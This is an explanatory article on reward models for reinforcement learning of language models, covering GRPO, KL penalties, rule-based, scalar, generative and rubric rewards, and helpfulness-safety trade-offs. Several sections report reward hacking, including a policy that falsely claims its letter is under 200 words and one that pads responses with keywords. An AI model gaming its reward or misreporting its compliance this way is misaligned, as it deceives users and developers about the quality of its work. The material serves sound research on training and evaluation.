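# Reward models for helpfulness and safety in the reinforcement learning of language models

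## How a reward trains a language model

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's responses. Developers need these scores for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which the language model produces responses and the score of each one determines whether similar responses become more or less likely. Two other stages normally come first. In pre-training, the language model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing, and in supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that a model trained only in these two stages may still be unhelpful, misleading or unsafe. Reinforcement learning is meant to correct these problems, but how well it can do so depends on the quality of the scores.

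The language model being trained is called the policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation. Here the situation is the prompt and the action is the response. The policy generates a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Because the tokens are drawn at random, the same prompt can yield different responses. Each response receives a number called the reward.

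### Where the number comes from

If a prompt asks for the sum of the real solutions of an equation and the answer is already known, a short program can compare the policy's final line with that answer. This is a rule-based reward, which a fixed check computes without any judgment. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning models this way, as it describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A mathematics response earned 1 if its answer matched the reference and 0 if it did not, and for programming problems the check ran the code against tests. DeepSeek left proofs out of the 26,000 mathematics questions because their correctness was too hard to determine.

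Suppose a man asks for help with a letter to his brother. Their mother can no longer live alone, he has looked after her for four years, and he wants his brother to take a turn without starting a quarrel. One response drafts a short, warm letter, another sets out dates and costs, and a third asks what the brother has already offered before drafting anything. Any of these might be the best, depending on facts about the family that the prompt leaves out, and two sensible readers who knew those facts could still disagree, so there is no final answer to compare with a reference. If the man asked for fewer than 200 words, a program can count them, but a letter within the limit may still be a bad one to send. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, argue that in writing and decision support, somebody has to define success separately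 for each prompt, and exact checks cover only part of that definition.

Liu and colleagues observe that people often find it much easier to say which of two letters is better than to write the ideal one. A reward model turns judgments of this kind into a score. It takes in a prompt and a response and returns a number that predicts what the judges would have approved ("Building the helpfulness reward model" covers the fitting). These predictions have errors, and much of the rest of this section covers what the training procedure does with them.

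Learned rewards began outside language. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, asked which was better, and fitted a reward function to the answers. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which people can recognise but would struggle to demonstrate or write as a formula. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues applied the idea to written instructions. They first fine-tuned a language model with supervised learning, then trained a reward model, then trained the language model against it with reinforcement learning. Their labelers preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

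### The training loop

The training loop is the same whatever supplies the reward. *DeepSeek-R1* gives figures for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with rule-based rewards alone. In each training step, the policy answered 32 questions 16 times each. The checker scored all 512 responses, and the optimiser then changed the policy's parameters slightly to make the better-scoring responses more probable and the worse-scoring ones less probable. Over 10,400 steps, accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

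For each token in a response, the gradient of its log-probability gives the direction in which to move the model's parameters to make that token more probable in that position. The optimiser moves the parameters in that direction if the response did well and in the opposite direction if it did badly, by an amount proportional to how well or badly it did. In the simplest version, every token in a response gets the same score, so a clumsy sentence in a good letter is reinforced along with the rest. Only training on many samples corrects this, because clumsy sentences appear more often in the worse letters.

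Clipping helps limit how much each update changes the policy. The optimiser compares a token's new probability with its probability under the version of the policy that generated the response. Once the ratio has moved past a set limit in the favoured direction, that token stops contributing to the update. This matters because the policy keeps changing as it trains on responses generated earlier. DeepSeek generated 8,192 responses at a time and trained on them in 16 batches, so by the last batch the policy differed slightly from the one that had generated them.

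### The objective and the KL penalty

The aim of all this fits in one line. Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for a response, $r(x,y)$ for its reward and $\pi$ for the policy. Training tries to find the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta \; \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The term on the left is the expected reward: the average over prompts, and over the responses the policy would give to them. Taken alone, it would favour any text at all that scores well. The term on the right is the KL penalty, short for Kullback–Leibler. It measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy of the policy as it stood after supervised fine-tuning, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The divergence is itself an average, taken over the policy's own responses, of

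$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

If the policy now gives a response ten times as often as the reference model would, that response contributes log 10, or about 2.3. Multiplying by $\beta$ lowers the response's reward by roughly 0.09 when $\beta$ is 0.04 and by roughly 0.002 when it is 0.001. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) reports a run with $\beta$ at 0.04, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports one at 0.001. The two papers write the penalty differently (one averages over tokens), so the comparison is only rough.

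The policy that maximizes the objective gives each response a probability proportional to the reference model's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$. If the reference model finds two letters equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, this policy prefers the higher-scoring letter by a factor of 2.7 when $\beta$ is 0.1. When $\beta$ is 0.01, the factor is about 22,000, so the policy almost never produces the other letter. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but the formula shows that a low $\beta$ greatly magnifies the effect of small differences in reward.

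That is reasonable if the differences are real. Liu and colleagues give the usual reason for the penalty: without it, the policy may drift far from the fine-tuned model and exploit weaknesses of the reward model instead of improving (reward hacking, discussed in "When the policy exploits the reward model"). The reference model's ability to write a good letter comes only from the earlier training stages, but it does produce ordinary, fluent text, and we have the most reason to trust a reward model's scores on text of that kind.

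Use of the penalty varies. DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so its penalty limited how fast the policy could move more than how far. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the algorithm Ouyang and colleagues used, deducts the penalty from the reward at each token. *DeepSeek-R1* notes that these deductions add up over the response and may indirectly discourage long ones. *AgentMath* (2025), a recipe for mathematics with tools, drops the penalty altogether to allow more exploration. Dropping it seems easier to defend when the reward comes from an exact check against a reference answer, which stays right however strange the policy's prose becomes. A reward model may score text inaccurately when it differs from the text the model was trained on.

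### Comparing a response with its group

A reward of 3 means little by itself. A reward model fitted to comparisons learns only how responses to the same prompt differ, so its scores might hover around 3 for the letter to the brother and around −2 for a request to shorten a speech, even if the letters are no better than the speeches. If the optimiser used raw rewards, it would make every letter more likely, good or bad, and every speech less likely. It therefore needs to subtract a baseline from each reward, and the difference is the response's advantage.

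PPO gets its baseline from a value model, a further network that predicts the reward from the text so far. This network is typically about as large as the policy and hard to train, since the reward arrives only after the final token. Shao and colleagues proposed a cheaper way in *DeepSeekMath*, which they named Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Sample a group of responses to the same prompt and let the group's mean reward be the baseline. They argued that this also suits reward models, which learn from comparisons between responses to the same question in the first place. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely the rewards spread:

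$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose four drafts of the letter receive rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The mean is 1.5, so the differences from it are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The squares of these differences average 1.25, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, about 1.118. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Now suppose the drafts are nearly tied, with rewards of 3.00, 3.01, 3.02 and 3.03. The differences and the standard deviation are both a hundred times smaller, so the advantages are the same as before.

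| Draft | Reward, far apart | Advantage | Reward, nearly tied | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1.34 | 3.00 | −1.34 |
| B | 1 | −0.45 | 3.01 | −0.45 |
| C | 2 | 0.45 | 3.02 | 0.45 |
| D | 3 | 1.34 | 3.03 | 1.34 |

The advantages are identical in the two groups, so the optimiser pushes D up and A down just as hard when a reader could hardly choose between them as when D is far better. (Implementations often add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as *ReMaRL* (2026) does. A constant of 0.0001 would lower the 1.34 in the nearly tied group to 1.33.)

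So when responses are about equally good, small errors in the reward model determine which responses the update favors. A gap of 0.03 may reflect only that letter D opens with a compliment. Random errors of this kind would mostly cancel over thousands of prompts and just waste computation. A reward model that consistently gives a hundredth of a point more for an opening compliment is worse, because every near-tie then pushes the language model toward opening with a compliment.

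Rule-based rewards mostly avoid this problem. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analyzes the case where every reward is 0 or 1. If all eight answers to a problem are right, or all eight are wrong, each reward equals the mean and there is no update. Otherwise the update's strength is proportional to the standard deviation, which is 0.5 when four of the eight are right and 0.33 when one is. From recorded success rates on about 216,000 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick estimated that 44% of groups of eight would produce no update. Ties like these have no effect on the model, although other methods try to avoid them because they look wasteful. Scores from a reward model hardly ever tie exactly, so four equally good letters still produce a full-strength update.

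A large error on one response does a different kind of damage, because it changes the mean and standard deviation used for the whole group. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) analyses this case. If the reward model in the example above mistakenly gives draft D a 13 instead of a 3, the advantages become −0.76, −0.57, −0.38 and 1.72. Draft C, which was better than average and should have gained probability, now loses it, and the differences between the advantages of A, B and C shrink to less than half their previous size.

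Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, tested whether the division does harm. They treat each reward as true quality plus noise. Because the division gives every group the same total spread, noise makes up a larger share of the update when the responses are closer in true quality. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 prompts from real conversations, scored by a reward model, once with the division and once without. Leaving it out raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction-following, from 48.7% to 52.6%, and on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard from 61.1% to 68.1%. It made little difference on mathematics problems with exact 0-or-1 rewards, as expected from their argument. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because another language model judged the responses,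 the error ranges on the creative-writing result overlap slightly, and a variant of the method that also rewarded diversity did 0.9 points worse on that test without the division. But work on image generators also supports removing the division. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls the magnified difference between nearly tied responses an "illusory advantage" and traces reward hacking to it, and *GARDO* (2025) reports that removing the standard deviation helps.

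As a simple remedy, Weng and colleagues subtract the group mean from each reward and multiply the result by 6, whatever the spread. On their scale from 0 to 1, rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 give advantages of −3, 0 and 3, while rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 give −0.3, 0 and 0.3. Standard GRPO, which divides by the group's standard deviation, would give both groups the same advantages. In a side experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, the version without the division improved faster and peaked higher. However, the fixed multiplier ties the strength of training to the units of the reward, so a developer who switches to a reward model with a wider range of scores has to choose a new multiplier.

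## Choosing what gives the reward: a rule, a scoring model or a written judgment

After DeepSeek-R1-Zero, DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1 for general use, which required both kinds of reward. DeepSeek used a rule wherever a program could check the answer and a reward model everywhere else. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2025) lists the prompts.

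| Kind of prompt | Number | What gave the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | Match with the reference answer |
| Programming competitions | 17,000 | Hidden test cases |
| Bug fixes from GitHub | 8,000 | Unit tests |
| Multiple-choice science | 22,000 | Match with the correct option |
| Logic and puzzles | 15,000 | Match with the correct option or number |
| Writing, editing, factual questions, role-play | 66,000 | Helpfulness reward model |
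| Requests that test harmlessness | 12,000 | Safety reward model |

Rules therefore gave the reward for 88,000 prompts, and a reward model gave it for 78,000. Whether a prompt got a rule depended on the form of its answer as much as on its subject. Each science question came with four to eight options, so a program only had to compare letters. However, a policy that guessed among four options would get the reward a quarter of the time. Factual questions went to the reward model even though many have a right answer, presumably because the answer can be worded in too many ways for a program to match.

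Even on general prompts, part of the reward came from rules. DeepSeek added two checks to the reward model's score, one for the required layout and one for language. It added the language check because DeepSeek-R1-Zero had mixed Chinese and English. This check computed the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language.

*DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons for not using reward models on reasoning prompts. DeepSeek had observed that these models are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training, and retraining them takes a lot of computation and complicates the pipeline. In the final stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek did use reward models on general prompts, but only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because using them for longer led to hacking (see "When the policy exploits the reward model").

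### Varying the prompts and the reward separately

DeepSeek's reasons concern what happens over a long training run. They do not show whether a reward model could teach mathematics at all, or whether a rule could teach conversation. Most training runs cannot answer this either, because they pair mathematics prompts with a rule and conversation prompts with a reward model. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the prompts and the reward separately.

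Every run started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter Alibaba model that had only been pre-trained, and used 5,000 prompts, the same PPO settings and no KL penalty. The prompts came from one of three pools or from a mixture of them. The pools were competition mathematics, "web" questions with reference answers (mostly in science and engineering), and chat requests, about 4% of which concerned mathematics or statistics. A rule gave mathematics answers a reward of 1 or 0. Correct answers to the web questions can take several forms, so a small language model compared the final answer with the reference. On any prompt, Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, could instead score the whole response without seeing a reference answer.

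| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | none | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | rule | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web | comparison with reference | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web | reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
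| Half mathematics, half chat | reward model | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat | reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

MATH500 and AIME are mathematics tests, and the last two columns give win rates in conversation against older versions of GPT-4. The policy trained on chat with a reward model did about as well on MATH500 as the policy trained on mathematics with a rule (79.2 against 79.8). It scored a little lower on the harder AIME problems (11.7 against 14.3) and much higher on AlpacaEval 2 (61.2 against 29.9). When Yin and colleagues repeated one configuration with a different random seed, the two runs differed by 2.0 points on MATH500, 1.5 on AIME and 1.5 on AlpacaEval 2. The MATH500 gap is smaller than this variation between seeds, the AIME gap is large enough to suggest a difference, and the AlpacaEval 2 gap is too large for the seed to explain.

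The rows between these two show that the improvement in conversation depended on the prompts as well as the reward model. Replacing the rule with the reward model added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 when training used mathematics prompts, and 12.7 when it used web questions. A rule gives a curt correct answer and a well-explained one the same reward of 1, so only the final answer affects training. A reward model can favour the better explanation, but this helped less on mathematics prompts than on web questions because correct answers to competition problems have few ways to differ in quality.

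Yin and colleagues found the same pattern with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 35.6 on AlpacaEval 2 after training on mathematics with the rule and 63.6 after training on chat with the reward model. The pattern also held for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, although its mathematics gains were small under every reward. Training with reward models of 3 and 4 billion parameters gave lower AlpacaEval 2 scores (about 54) than training with the 8-billion one, but still much higher scores than any rule.

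### How far this conflicts with DeepSeek's caution

These results are only weak evidence against DeepSeek's decision to keep reward models out of mathematics, because the runs were much shorter. Each run updated the policy 240 times, compared with 10,400 updates for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. That is within the 400 updates for which DeepSeek itself allowed preference rewards. The experiment does not show what happens over thousands of further updates, when the policy has had time to find the reward model's errors.

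It is also unclear what the mathematics gains consist of. In Yin and colleagues' chat runs, the first 1,000 prompts raised MATH500 from 71.6 to 76.4, more than half of the full gain. Such quick progress suggests that training mostly brought out an ability the model had acquired in pre-training. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on open-ended prompts, using random numbers as the reward as a control. Its MATH score rose from 54.0 to 59.7, compared with 59.6 under a real reward model. Neither reward helped the 7-billion-parameter version. If random numbers can produce a gain this large on one Qwen model, similar gains under two different rewards are weak evidence that the model learns mathematics from both.

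Yin and colleagues ran no random-reward control, but they checked whether the policy had only learned to present its answers properly. They sorted its mistakes on MATH500 into format errors and reasoning errors, and reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of problems to about 20%. But they also counted responses that degenerate into repetition or just restate the problem as reasoning errors, so a policy that had only learned to finish its answers cleanly would also seem to reason better.

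The chat scores have a weakness too, because a language model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, rated the responses instead of people, and it may favor the same kinds of responses as the reward model. When Yin and colleagues used Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge instead, the order stayed the same, but the gap on AlpacaEval 2 shrank from 31 points to 13 (21.9 against 8.9). The chat-trained policy wrote longer answers, about 730 tokens against 440, but length explains little of its lead. AlpacaEval 2 adjusts for length, and on Arena-Hard, adjusting for length and formatting left the lead almost unchanged.

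The two positions are therefore compatible. A short run can use a reward model on any kind of prompt without visibly harming performance on mathematics, and conversational prompts need a reward model or something like it. The case for a rule is stronger in a long run on mathematics, because the reference answer is still correct after 10,000 updates.

Most developers want both abilities, and the order of training seems to matter. Yin and colleagues got their best MATH500 score, 83.2, by training first on mathematics with the rule and then on chat with the reward model. The resulting model scored 48.8 on AlpacaEval 2. When they reversed the order, the mathematics stage lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score from 61.2 to 52.2. DeepSeek also used the reward models last, but the reason it gave was the risk of reward hacking.

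### Judges that write before they score

The reward models described so far are scalar, meaning they give a single number with no explanation. A generative reward model is a language model that writes an assessment before giving a verdict. DeepSeek used one while collecting supervised training data for DeepSeek-R1. For questions whose answers couldn't be checked by a rule, it gave DeepSeek-V3, an earlier general-purpose model, the question, the reference answer and the response, and asked for an analysis followed by "correct" or "incorrect". This is still close to checking, because the judge can compare the response with a reference. The letter to the brother has no reference answer, so the judge has to rely on its own assessment.

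Many generative reward models compare two responses and name the better one. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, describe how developers usually turn this verdict into a reward. The policy writes one extra response as a benchmark, and the reward model compares a sampled response with it. The reward is the probability that the model prefers the sampled response.

This works badly once the judge reasons in writing. After it has written three paragraphs in favour of response A, the probability of the verdict "A" is close to 1 whether A is slightly better or far better. A good letter and an excellent one might both score about 0.99, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation would then make the meaningless difference between their scores as large as a real one.

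Wang and colleagues compared a scalar and a generative reward model, both trained from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the same 40,500 human comparisons. Only the generative model was also given the explanations that came with the comparisons. It was clearly better at picking the preferred response of a pair, but barely better as a source of reward. The policy trained with it scored 31.4 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 30.5 for the scalar model's.

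The remedy is to ignore the probabilities and count wins. The judge compares the sampled responses, and each response gets a reward proportional to the number of others it beats. If the verdicts form a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the method drops the verdicts that had the least support when the judge repeated the comparison. Counting wins raised the AlpacaEval 2 score to 36.4, and taking the majority of eight verdicts per comparison raised it to 37.8.

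When the judge compares responses only with others in the same group, it is doubtful that win counts reflect how large the differences in quality are, although Wang and colleagues argue that they do. If the judge orders four letters consistently, they always win 3, 2, 1 and 0 comparisons, however close they are in quality, and the advantages are the same as in the nearly tied example of the previous section. A second version of the method partly avoids this problem by comparing each response with a fixed set of "anchor" responses from a fixed reference model, so two equally good letters that beat the same anchors get equal rewards. With an 8-billion-parameter judge and eight votes, this version did best, scoring 41.3 against 33.2 for the scalar model.

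The improvement takes a lot of computation. In DeepSeek's groups of 16 responses, comparing every pair would take 120 written judgments per prompt, or 3,840 for a step of 32 prompts. Taking eight votes on each pair would raise that to 30,720. A scalar model would score each of the step's 512 responses once, without generating any text. Using anchors does not always reduce the number of comparisons. With eight anchors, a group of 16 needs 128, slightly more than comparing all pairs.

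### Scoring with a rubric

Another way to get a number out of a written judgment is to ask smaller questions. A rubric lists the criteria for one prompt, and a judge applies them to each response separately, so there is no need to compare responses at all. In the method of Weng and colleagues, a strong language model (GPT-5 in their experiments) reads the prompt before training starts and writes the criteria, each with a weight. It sees no responses, and every response to the prompt faces the same list. During training, another language model judges each criterion separately and answers yes, part or no, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. The rubric score is the weighted average:

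$$s_r = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of a criterion and $v_i$ the value of the judge's answer. A rubric for the letter to the brother might look like this, with the three responses from the previous section.

| Criterion | Weight | Short, warm letter | Letter with dates and costs | Question before drafting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the brother plainly to take a turn | 4 | part | yes | no |
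| Avoids blaming him for the past four years | 3 | yes | part | yes |
| Proposes something definite he can agree to | 2 | no | yes | no |
| Sounds like family | 1 | yes | no | no |
| **Rubric score** | | **0.60** | **0.75** | **0.30** |

The warm letter scores 4 × 0.5 + 3 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 6 points out of 10, and the letter with dates scores 7.5. The third response is a question about what the brother has already offered. It may well be the most useful response, but it scores only 3, because whoever wrote the criteria assumed that a good response contains a letter. Omissions like this give the policy an incentive to avoid useful behavior that the criteria leave out, so a policy trained on many such rubrics would stop asking questions.

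Weng and colleagues add two further scores. A program checks explicit constraints, such as the limit of 200 words, and the code score $s_c$ is the share of checks that the response passes. The judge also gives the whole response an overall mark out of 10, and dividing it by 10 gives $s_g$. The reward is

$$R = \frac{s_r + s_c + \alpha s_g}{2 + \alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the overall mark. Suppose the warm letter keeps to the limit and gets an overall mark of 8, while the letter with dates runs to 230 words and gets 6. With $\alpha$ at 1, the rewards are 0.80 and 0.45, so 30 extra words cost the second letter far more than its better rubric score had gained. If its writer cuts it to 190 words and the other marks stay the same, its reward is 0.78, just below the warm letter.

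Weng and colleagues lower $\alpha$ gradually during training because they expected the overall mark to matter most early on, but they did not test other schedules. In this example, the two letters tie when $\alpha$ reaches 0.75, and below that the letter with dates scores higher. The same pair would therefore push the policy toward warmth early in training and toward dates later.

Simply adding up the scores also lets strengths make up for failures, and developers differ on whether to allow that. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) divides the criteria into hard rules, which a response either satisfies or breaks, and principles, which it satisfies to a degree. The reward is the number of hard rules satisfied plus a fraction, always less than 1, for the principles. If the word limit is a hard rule and the letters are otherwise equal on hard rules, the letter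 of 230 words scores lower, however warm it is. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is stricter and sets the whole reward to zero if a response fails any criterion that the rubric marks as essential.

Yu and colleagues also choose between a rule and a judge for each criterion rather than for each prompt. They work with questions about images, where a program can check the final number but may not be able to check the description that led to it. For a checkable criterion, a language model extracts the relevant value from the response and a program compares it with the reference. They withhold the reference from the extracting model, which might otherwise copy the right value from it when the response lacks that value. A judge scores the remaining criteria. On three training datasets, this raised the average over 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points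 compared with rules alone.

### Rubrics against scalar reward models in training

Two experiments kept the prompts and optimiser fixed and compared rubric rewards with Skywork-Reward-V2, the scalar model from Yin and colleagues' experiment. Weng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on instruction-following, writing and decision-support prompts. Jiang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy on general instructions, with a rubric judge modelled on *Rubrics as Rewards*, a 2025 method from Gunjal and colleagues. The table gives the results for a rubric without additional scores.

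| Policy | Test | Mainly measures | Scalar reward model | Rubric alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | IFEval | Explicit instructions | 56.1 | 64.7 |
| 7 billion parameters | IFBench | Explicit instructions | 17.9 | 18.9 |
| 7 billion parameters | WritingBench | Writing | 58.7 | 57.9 |
| 3 billion parameters | IFEval | Explicit instructions | 32.8 | 35.4 |
| 3 billion parameters | FollowBench | Explicit instructions | 47.6 | 47.3 |
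| 3 billion parameters | AlpacaEval 2 | Conversation | 22.4 | 21.1 |
| 3 billion parameters | Arena-Hard | Conversation | 33.7 | 30.5 |

The two experiments mostly agree test by test, even though the rubric's average is 3.0 points higher than the scalar model's in the first and 0.5 lower in the second. Rubrics tend to do better where the prompt states its requirements, as in "use exactly three paragraphs", and the scalar model does better on writing and conversation, where much of what readers like is hard to list in advance. Training with the scalar model even made Weng and colleagues' policy slightly worse at IFEval than before training (57.1).

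Adding the overall mark and the code checks improved the rubric's results on all three of Weng and colleagues' tests. The average rose to 49.9, compared with 44.2 for the scalar model, but the lead on writing was only 0.6 points. Used alone, the overall mark, a grade out of ten from a capable language model, was a poor substitute for a reward model. It improved writing by 2.8 points, whereas the much smaller scalar model improved it by 8.3.

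Neither comparison is quite fair, because the systems differ in size as well as in method. Weng and colleagues compared GPT-5 and a 35-billion-parameter judge, used together, with an 8-billion-parameter scalar model. Jiang and colleagues used the cheaper GPT-4o-mini as the judge, which may be why their rubric did less well.

The resources needed also depend on the set-up. Jiang and colleagues found that the scalar model added 8% to the time of each training step and the rubric judge added 6%, but the judge ran on OpenAI's computers, so its figure leaves out most of its computation. Weng and colleagues' method requires five judgments for every response, one for each of the rubric's four criteria and one for an overall mark, but they needed no human comparisons and trained no reward model.

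### What can go wrong with written judgments

A judge that only reads a response may accept what the response claims about itself. Liu and Wang trained policies with several reward models and found that the most accurate pairwise rubric model produced a policy whose responses asserted that they met the requirements. For example, a 230-word letter might end with "as you asked, this is under 200 words." That policy did worse than it had before training on IFEval, which checks responses with a program. Liu and Wang's own judge can therefore write and run short programs to count words or search for forbidden terms, and it did so in 59% of its assessments in their training data.

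This failure shows that a reward model can be good at picking the better of two existing responses and still be bad to train against (discussed in "Testing a reward model before training on it"). Liu and Wang saw a related effect when they trained the model that writes the rubrics. Rewarding it for criteria that led to the right preference made its verdicts more accurate but its rubrics less faithful to the task. A criterion such as "includes at least three examples" may distinguish the two responses being compared even if the user didn't want three examples.

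The written reasons may also have little to do with the verdict. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, trained a generative reward model to compare two responses criterion by criterion before naming a winner. They then rewarded it only for naming the right winner. The accuracy of its final verdicts rose from 72.8% to 74.9%, while the accuracy of its judgments on single criteria fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Because the reward didn't depend on those judgments, the model could pick a winner from surface features such as length and then write criteria that favored that response.

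Chen and colleagues reduced the problem by training a second model to judge one criterion at a time without access to the final verdict. They then froze this model and rewarded the main model for matching its judgments. Accuracy rose to 63.4% on single criteria and 76.2% on final verdicts. When they also used high-quality reference rubrics to guide the main model's choice of criteria during training, the two figures reached 65.8% and 76.7%. Without a check like the second model, a judge's explanation of why a response scored well may be a justification that the judge composed afterwards.

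### Stretching rules to open-ended text

Jiang and colleagues tried to avoid using judges during training. They start from good example answers, called references, and turn each into something a program can check. Before training, a language model lists the key points in each reference and picks out the keywords that express them, which make up about 15% of the text. It also writes short programs to check style, such as length and formatting. During training, only the programs run, and the reward is the average of the content and style scores.

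The content score depends on the order of keywords. For each key point, the program lists the keywords in order of appearance, once for the reference and once for the response. It then finds the longest sequence of keywords that occurs in the same order in both lists, divides its length by that of the longer list, and averages the results over all key points. Suppose the reference letter contains "Mum", "four years", "your turn" and "March". A response with "Mum", "your turn" and "March" in that order matches three out of four, so it scores 0.75. A response that contains all four but repeats them until its list has ten entries scores at most 0.4.

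That penalty for repetition was essential. When Jiang and colleagues replaced it with the plain share of keywords present, the policy learned to write very long responses that included as many keywords as possible, and its average score over five tests of open-ended tasks fell from 31.1 to 17.8. The policy exploited the rule even though the rule was exact. DeepSeek's rule for mathematics is hard to exploit because a matching answer is very nearly what the developer wants, whereas keywords are only a sign of a good letter, and a policy can include them without writing a good one.

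The full method averaged 31.1, compared with 28.8 for the scalar model and 28.3 for the rubric judge. Preparing the checks for 10,000 prompts cost about $21, and running them lengthened training by less than 1%. A policy trained on 5,000 mathematics problems with ordinary rules and 5,000 open-ended prompts with keyword rules did as well on mathematics as one trained on 10,000 mathematics problems, and far better on open-ended tasks.

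However, the method needs reference answers, and training on these alone gives much of the benefit. Supervised fine-tuning on 100,000 of them, with no reward, reached 30.5. The rule also favours responses that resemble the references. Jiang and colleagues give each prompt three references to allow for different approaches. But if all three reference letters propose dates, a warm letter that leaves the dates for a phone call will score badly, even if the brother would have liked it.

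### A policy that judges itself

DeepSeek has since stopped using scalar reward models. For its V4 models, released in 2026, it kept rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, it wrote rubrics and had a generative reward model apply them. The policy itself serves as this reward model. Reinforcement learning trains the same network to answer prompts and to assess answers, so the network can use what it learns about reasoning for both. DeepSeek says that this makes the scores robust and that it needed only a small, varied set of human annotations.

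The arrangement deals with one of DeepSeek's two earlier objections to reward models. No separate model needs retraining when the policy changes, because the judge improves along with it. The other objection, reward hacking, is harder to answer. If the network wrongly treats an opening compliment as a sign of a considerate letter, it may both write such openings and score them highly, and there is no second model with different biases to score them lower. Human annotations and explicit rubrics can correct such errors only where somebody has thought to look for them.

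## One reward model or two

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1 with two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, although a single network can score both kinds of prompt. Developers usually separate them because a preference pair has two responses to the same prompt and a label for the better one, and the more helpful response can be the less safe one.

### How the objectives conflict

Suppose the man who wrote to his brother also asks how to get his mother, who is often confused, to sign over control of her savings. One response suggests what to tell her and advises asking in the evening, when she is tired. Another declines in one sentence. The first response is more helpful but less safe because it does what he asked. A rater who can give only one label has to weigh helpfulness against safety, and the label records only which response the rater preferred.

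*Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) gives examples in which every response has a score for each quality.

| Request | Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A senator's home address | Gives an address | 9.63 | −30.25 |
| A senator's home address | Declines | −0.46 | 15.13 |
| Help with a phishing website | Declines, offers legitimate guidance | 11.81 | 12.31 |
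| Help with a phishing website | Declines, warns that phishing is a crime | −5.06 | 18.50 |

Suppose a rater counts one point of harmlessness as worth $w$ points of helpfulness. Giving the address gains 10.09 points of helpfulness and loses 45.38 of harmlessness, so the rater prefers it only if $w$ is below 0.22. For the phishing request, offering legitimate guidance gains 16.87 points and loses 6.19, so the rater prefers it whenever $w$ is below about 2.7. The two scales have no common unit, so the values of $w$ mean little on their own. But a rater with a weight of 1 and a rater with a weight of 3 would agree about the address and disagree about the phishing request. A reward model fitted to both raters' labels learns a compromise that neither chose, and nobody can recover the weights from the labels afterwards.

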